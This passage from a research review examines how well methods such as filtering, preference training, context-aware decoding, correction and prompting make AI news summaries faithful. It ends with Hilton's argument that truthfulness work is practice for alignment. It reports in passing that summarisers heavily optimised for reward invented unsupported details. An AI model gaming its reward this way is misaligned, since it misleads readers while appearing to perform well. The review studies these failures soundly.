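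Several articles about one event are not independent either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when a model judge compared reviews of the same scientific papers. The researchers drew whole papers at random 10,000 times, varied the judge's error rates each time, and recalculated the result. A news test could draw whole events the same way. If Chrome's cutoff was January 2025, the audit's roughly 3,800 later articles should be enough to detect changes of this size in either accuracy or slant, unless a few big stories dominate them.

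## Methods that make summaries more faithful, and whether they work on new topics

Developers can try to make a summariser more faithful by changing its training, the rule for choosing each word, or the prompt, or by editing the finished summary. Researchers have tested most of these methods on articles from the same collections and years as the model's training data. A method can do well on such a test and still fail on more recent news, so the choice of test articles matters as much as the size of the improvement.

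### Removing unsupported references

Models fine-tuned on XSum learned to add facts partly because many of its reference summaries contain details that the article lacks. Removing the affected article-summary pairs discards most of the data. The filter in *CaPE* (2021) left 50,270 of 204,017 training pairs. A filter in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), which required every name in the reference to appear in the article, left about 62,700. CNN and Daily Mail summaries are cleaner, but around 30% still name something the article does not.

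Filtering also throws away good text. If a reference summary of the Aldmouth vote has four supported facts and one unsupported one, the name of the county, removing the pair also discards the four supported facts. *CaPE* warns that models trained on filtered data may write less complete or less fluent summaries. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) proposes rewriting the faulty references instead, which keeps every pair in use.

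A gentler method uses the training loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to a reference summary. Details in the reference that are missing from the article are often improbable. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) first trained a headline model on all the examples, then continued training without those that had the highest loss. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) applied the idea to single tokens. It trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps ignored the half of the tokens with the highest loss. The summaries became more factual, and their ROUGE scores stayed about the same.

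A high loss can also mean that a word is correct but unusual, such as an obscure councillor's surname. Checking directly for unsupported names avoids this problem. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) used unsupported names to separate clean training examples from faulty ones and compared their losses. It then proposed a finer-grained version of loss truncation and simple rules for cleaning the data.

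None of these results shows that filtering helps with new topics, because the test articles date from the same years as the training articles. Song and colleagues' swapped-name experiment is better evidence, and filtering helped only slightly in it. That makes sense, because filtering removes training examples whose summaries add facts but doesn't supply examples in which the article contradicts what the model has learned.

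### Learning from human preferences

A model can also learn from people's choices between summaries instead of imitating references. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study by OpenAI, hired people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used the choices to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the first:

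P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. The researchers then adjusted the summariser by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. For a post x and a summary y, the reward was

R = r(x, y) − β × log[P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the penalty's weight. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the rate was 43%.

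The researchers then gave CNN and Daily Mail articles to a version with 6.7 billion parameters, without training it on any news summaries. People rated its summaries almost as highly as those of an equally large model trained on that collection, although its summaries were only about half as long. OpenAI also reports that they scored higher than the human-written references after adjusting for length. But the references are a weak comparison, since the same raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

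This transfer is weak evidence of truthfulness. The raters chose the better summary overall, and their instructions listed accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. They also scored some summaries separately for accuracy, meaning faithfulness to the text. A summary with any unsupported detail could score at most 5 out of 7. Training on preferences improved the accuracy of the Reddit summaries, but it improved their coverage more. OpenAI acknowledged that the models could still write inaccurate summaries.

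The reward model learned to detect some factual errors. When the researchers reversed people's roles in a reference summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it also tended to give long summaries higher scores, and optimising a summariser too strongly for reward made its summaries worse. In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised model wrote that the person kept postponing it for "logistics reasons", which the post never mentions.

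The news articles were also only partly new to the models. They were longer than Reddit posts and written in a different style, but the models had been trained on news during pretraining, and these articles were at least five years old. The result shows that what a model learns about good summaries can carry over to another kind of text, but not how the model handles an article that contradicts what it learned in training.

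### Rewarding faithfulness directly

Some recent methods reward faithfulness directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes FaithRL, which scores each step of a small model's reasoning as it answers questions from a supplied text. When training rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning behind those answers became less faithful to the text. A summariser rewarded for true statements could likewise become less faithful by learning to add correct background from memory.

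FaithRL's gains appeared to extend to mathematics and common-sense reasoning, which it was not built for, but it was not tested on news summaries. The researchers caution that larger models may respond differently. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) does work on summaries, and trains on the unsupported stretches of text.

Training a model to avoid one fault can leave others in place or make them worse. CLIFF improved summaries of recent BBC articles but not of CNN articles, and training NeuS-Title for balance made its summaries less faithful.

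### Context-aware decoding

Software can also favour the article while the model is writing, with no further training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every word, once with the article in the prompt and once without it. Each run gives every candidate word a logit, the raw score that the software later converts into a probability. The method combines the two:

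score = (1 + a) × logit with the article − a × logit without it

If a is zero, this is ordinary decoding. A larger a gives more credit to words that the article made likelier. With invented logits for PEGASUS's mistake about Joe Biden, and a = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Title | Logit with the article | Logit without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
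| Vice President | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

Ordinary decoding would pick "Vice President", because its logit of 2.2 is higher than the 2.0 for "President". But the article raised the logit for "President" by 1.5 and lowered the one for "Vice President" by 0.3, and the new score gives extra weight to those changes. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "President" would rise from 45% to 67%. Any a above about 0.11 gives the right title the higher score.

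Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for news summaries, which raised the scores of all eight models they tested. On an automatic measure of factuality, LLaMA 30B rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. The method helped most when the text contradicted what the model had learned. On questions about passages with swapped names, LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time with a = 1, up from 9.6%. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Current chat models also follow instructions and usually keep to a supplied text, so they probably have less to gain.

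Part of the improvement in summaries may come from less random word choice. The software in these tests picked at random among the likelier words, and multiplying the logits by 1.5 makes such picks less random. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, removed this effect by always taking the most likely word. With Llama 3 70B, context-aware decoding then slightly lowered an automatic faithfulness score, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. But it raised the score from 61.2 to 73.6 on summaries of side topics in long conversations.

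### When context-aware decoding does harm

The subtraction penalises any word the model would have expected without the article, including correct ones. This does the most damage when the article matches what the model already expects. When Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to match the answers Llama 3 70B already gave from memory, the model answered 88.2% of the questions correctly with ordinary decoding and 64.0% with context-aware decoding. A summariser handles both familiar and unfamiliar stories, so a fixed value of a will be wrong for many of them.

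Their own method, AdaCAD, chooses a separately for each word. It sets a to the difference between the probabilities with and without the text, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Accuracy stayed at 86.4% on the matching passages. On passages with swapped names, it was 62.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for the fixed rule. AdaCAD also had the best faithfulness scores on both news collections.

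In the Biden example, AdaCAD's formula gives a value of about 0.10, just below the 0.11 needed to change the title. For summaries, however, Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.3, which is enough to change it.

Strong settings can also damage the wording. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that with a = 1, Qwen 2.5 7B stopped early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", while Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then copied more of the passage. These were short answers to questions, but a summary could also lose a surname or run on.

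The same study tested cases where the passage was wrong and the model's memory was right. Context-aware methods gave the correct answer less than 3.5% of the time, and ordinary decoding did little better. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a method that gives more weight to the passage if the model is more certain with it than without it, and otherwise moves back towards the model's memory. This raised the share of correct answers to between 16% and 33%.

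That may improve an assistant's answers to questions, but it's the wrong rule for summarising a new article. In the Biden example, the model gives "Vice President" a probability of 88% without the article, while its top choice with the article gets only 55%. The method would therefore follow the model's memory and keep the outdated title.

All these methods need access to the model's logits, so a publisher using a commercial model through an ordinary API usually cannot apply them, though the model's developer can. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues separately measured faithfulness on news published after a model's training cutoff. Their best evidence for unfamiliar topics comes from question-answering tests with swapped names. Many of the CNN and Daily Mail articles were already in common pretraining data.

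### Correcting a finished summary

Another option is to let the model write a summary and then look for errors in it. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compared two existing systems that do this, CoVe and RARR, on 819 summaries from a collection built by changing names and other details in summaries of 2023 news. Both systems have a model write questions about the summary, answer them from a source of evidence, and rewrite the summary to fit the answers. The main tests used GPT-4o mini.

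A model judge scored the factuality of the results out of 100. A separate entailment model estimated how likely each corrected summary was to contradict the correct one:

| Evidence used | RARR, factuality | RARR, contradiction | CoVe, factuality | CoVe, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 62 | 40% | 45 | 42% |
| Google extracts | 56 | 32% | 50 | 34% |
| Bing extracts | 60 | 35% | 46 | 35% |
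| DuckDuckGo extracts | 49 | 40% | 42 | 41% |
| The original article | 67 | 19% | 63 | 18% |

The original article was clearly the best evidence. Web search reduced contradictions in most cases, but it did not raise RARR's factuality score above what the model achieved from memory. Longer passages from the retrieved pages worked less well than short extracts, often because they were irrelevant. If a product already has the article, searching the web to check the summary mostly adds unhelpful text.

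A correction can also introduce new faults. One altered summary called the failing start-up Ozy Media "thriving". RARR changed this to "struggling" and left most of the sentence unchanged. CoVe's version reported that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and then that there was no information about the arrest. RARR's prompt included six worked examples, which probably explains its lighter edits. In a small test with ten summaries, 25 people rated the quality of RARR's corrections at 0.68 out of 1 on average and CoVe's at 0.54.

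These stories were probably not new to GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024. A search about a story from last night would find fewer pages, and many would be out of date. For the Aldmouth article, a search might find the second newspaper and lead the model to change the number of petition signatures from 12,000 to 1,200. The summary would then be truer but no longer faithful to its source.

Software can also choose among sentences instead of rewriting them. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores each candidate sentence for factuality and selects a set that fits a length limit. The accuracy of the detector scoring the sentences limits how faithful the summary can be, and detectors have done poorly on hard cases.

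### Listing the facts before writing

A prompt can make the model extract the main facts before it summarises them. NTS-CoT, Lyu and colleagues' method for news timelines, has the model answer five questions about each article: what happened, who was involved, where, when, and with what result. The model then writes a summary from its answers and the article. For each date on the timeline, it merges summaries of the same event, works out which facts led to which, and adds missing links, such as the medical reason for Saleh's journey.

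Volunteers compared 217 of these merged summaries with those of an earlier method. They preferred NTS-CoT for faithfulness 67.7% of the time and for completeness 54.4% of the time. The completeness result could easily be chance, since about one in five samples of this size would show a gap as large if the methods were equally good. These preferences also don't measure how often the summaries contain errors, because a preferred summary can still have mistakes.

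The five questions raised the automatic scores more than the later merging step did. Without them, the score for picking the right dates fell from 0.541 to 0.521 in one collection and from 0.305 to 0.284 in another. All three collections were public before the model used, Llama 3 8B, came out in 2024, so the method is untested on new events.

*NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh, 2026) used separate software to find the names and unusually prominent terms in an article, then added them to the prompt. On 1,500 news articles, with Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 as the summarisers, this reduced hallucinated names and similar details by about 60%. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The summaries also drifted towards the political centre and used less emotional language, so the method would not suit someone who wants to preserve the article's tone.

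*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* describes an older, stricter method. The model first lists the names to use in the summary, and software deletes any that are not in the article before the model writes the summary.

Lists of names should work on new topics in principle, because the software takes the names from the article and doesn't need to know who the people are. But a list doesn't record who did what, so it can't prevent misattribution, the most common fault in the browser audit. It may also miss titles, as ENT apparently did.

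### Stating the date and asking for quotations

Telling a model when its knowledge ends is one way to try to prevent outdated claims. Alessa and colleagues tested this on small models, using pairs of true and negated news statements from after the cutoff. With the warning, the share of pairs that Llama 3 8B got right fell from 21% to 18%, and for Phi-3 mini it fell from 8% to 2%. Llama rejected more statements of both kinds, so it caught 63% of the false ones instead of 42% but accepted only 50% of the true ones instead of 75%.

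Asking the models to label their confidence as high or low worked better for two of the three. Phi-3 mini rose from 8% to 29%, but Llama 3 8B fell to 19%. The labels were of little use to readers, since Llama 3 8B marked at least 98% of its answers as highly confident.

The warning could work differently for a summariser, because it is given the article. A sensible prompt would state the cutoff, today's date and the article's date, and tell the model to use the article's version where it differs from what the model learned in training. No published study appears to have tested such a prompt on summaries of recent news. The instruction to prefer the article has the best support, because models in Jeripity Venkata's tests nearly always followed a document when the prompt told them to use nothing else. The dates may help less, since open models made little use of ordinary dates in the study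 by Ahmed and colleagues.

It is easier to see why requiring a quotation for each claim should help. The model writes a claim and copies the words in the article that support it, and ordinary software checks that the article contains those exact words. In the Aldmouth summary, a reader would see the claim that the charge starts on 1 May next to the words "from 1 March", and the model would have nothing to quote for the claim about London since 2003. The check requires no knowledge of the story, so it should work equally well on a new topic.

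This reasoning has not yet been tested directly on news summaries. A genuine quotation can also fail to support the claim beside it, so a person or a program still has to compare the two. Checking quotations also would not detect slant that comes from leaving facts out.

### Truthful models as practice for stronger ones

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that work on truthfulness is valuable beyond the products it improves. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* proposes building competitive language models that rarely state negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have detected this. Writing "Vice President Biden" when the article says "President" would count, but repeating the newspaper's figure of 12,000 signatures would not, because the model has no way to detect the typing error.

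The "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with very broad abilities. It is aligned if it does what people want. Hilton thinks working on truthfulness is good practice for alignment because the two problems have a similar structure. Both involve general-purpose systems that must stay competitive, and even rare failures matter in both. Human approval is an imperfect guide to either, since people can approve of a convincing falsehood. Both problems also divide into two tasks: finding a training objective that produces the right behaviour on familiar inputs, and making sure it continues when the inputs change.

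The focus on negligence separates alignment failures, where a model could have got a fact right but didn't, from ignorance, where it never had the information. Hilton concedes that this makes the target more ambiguous, because someone has to judge whether the model could have got a fact right.

The post suggests that 99.9% of a system's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers should be unable to elicit one within ten exchanges. The browsers in the 2026 audit contradicted their article in 2.5% of sentences, which is 25 times the 0.1% that the first target allows, though some of those errors were trivial and a sentence isn't the same as a claim.

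Hilton answers several possible objections, including that the work is too far from the central problems of alignment. Hilton accepts this concern and suggests keeping some projects aimed at particular methods, but also thinks that practical work may help with risks nobody has described well yet. This argument is more convincing if alignment is easy enough that simple methods might be enough, since testing them on real systems is then valuable. Such tests will contribute less if alignment needs new theory.

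Another objection is that truthful models may need to browse the web, giving AI systems more contact with the outside world. Hilton replies that only very tight restrictions on access would make research much safer, and that it is better to discover problems while the stakes are low. Critics can also argue that companies will improve truthfulness anyway because it sells, and that success will attract more investment in powerful AI. Hilton expects companies to focus less on negligent falsehoods in particular, but recommends caution about what to publish and release. That expectation is less convincing now that several companies publish or compete on measures of faithfulness.

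The most serious objection came from a commenter on the post, who argued that researchers might get honest answers to the great majority of questions by staying close to what the model has seen, and then treat the remaining questions as minor. The commenter thought those questions contain nearly the whole alignment problem. Hilton proposed adversarial training in response, which means searching for tasks that make the model state negligent falsehoods and then training it to do better on them. The commenter replied that adding labelled examples of hard cases only extends the range of familiar inputs and gives no assurance about inputs outside it.

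Song and colleagues trained a model on swapped names, which greatly reduced its errors on swapped names. Because the training and the test used the same kind of change, the result doesn't settle whether the method works on new topics. A stricter test would train a model on swapped names and then count the errors in its summaries of real changes of office from after its training cutoff. News suits such tests because it keeps producing facts that no model has trained on.

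Another commenter doubted that success would last even then, because methods that keep today's models honest might stop working on more capable ones, much as children stop believing in Santa Claus when they grow up. Testing whether news summaries stay truthful on new events can't show whether much stronger systems would stay truthful.
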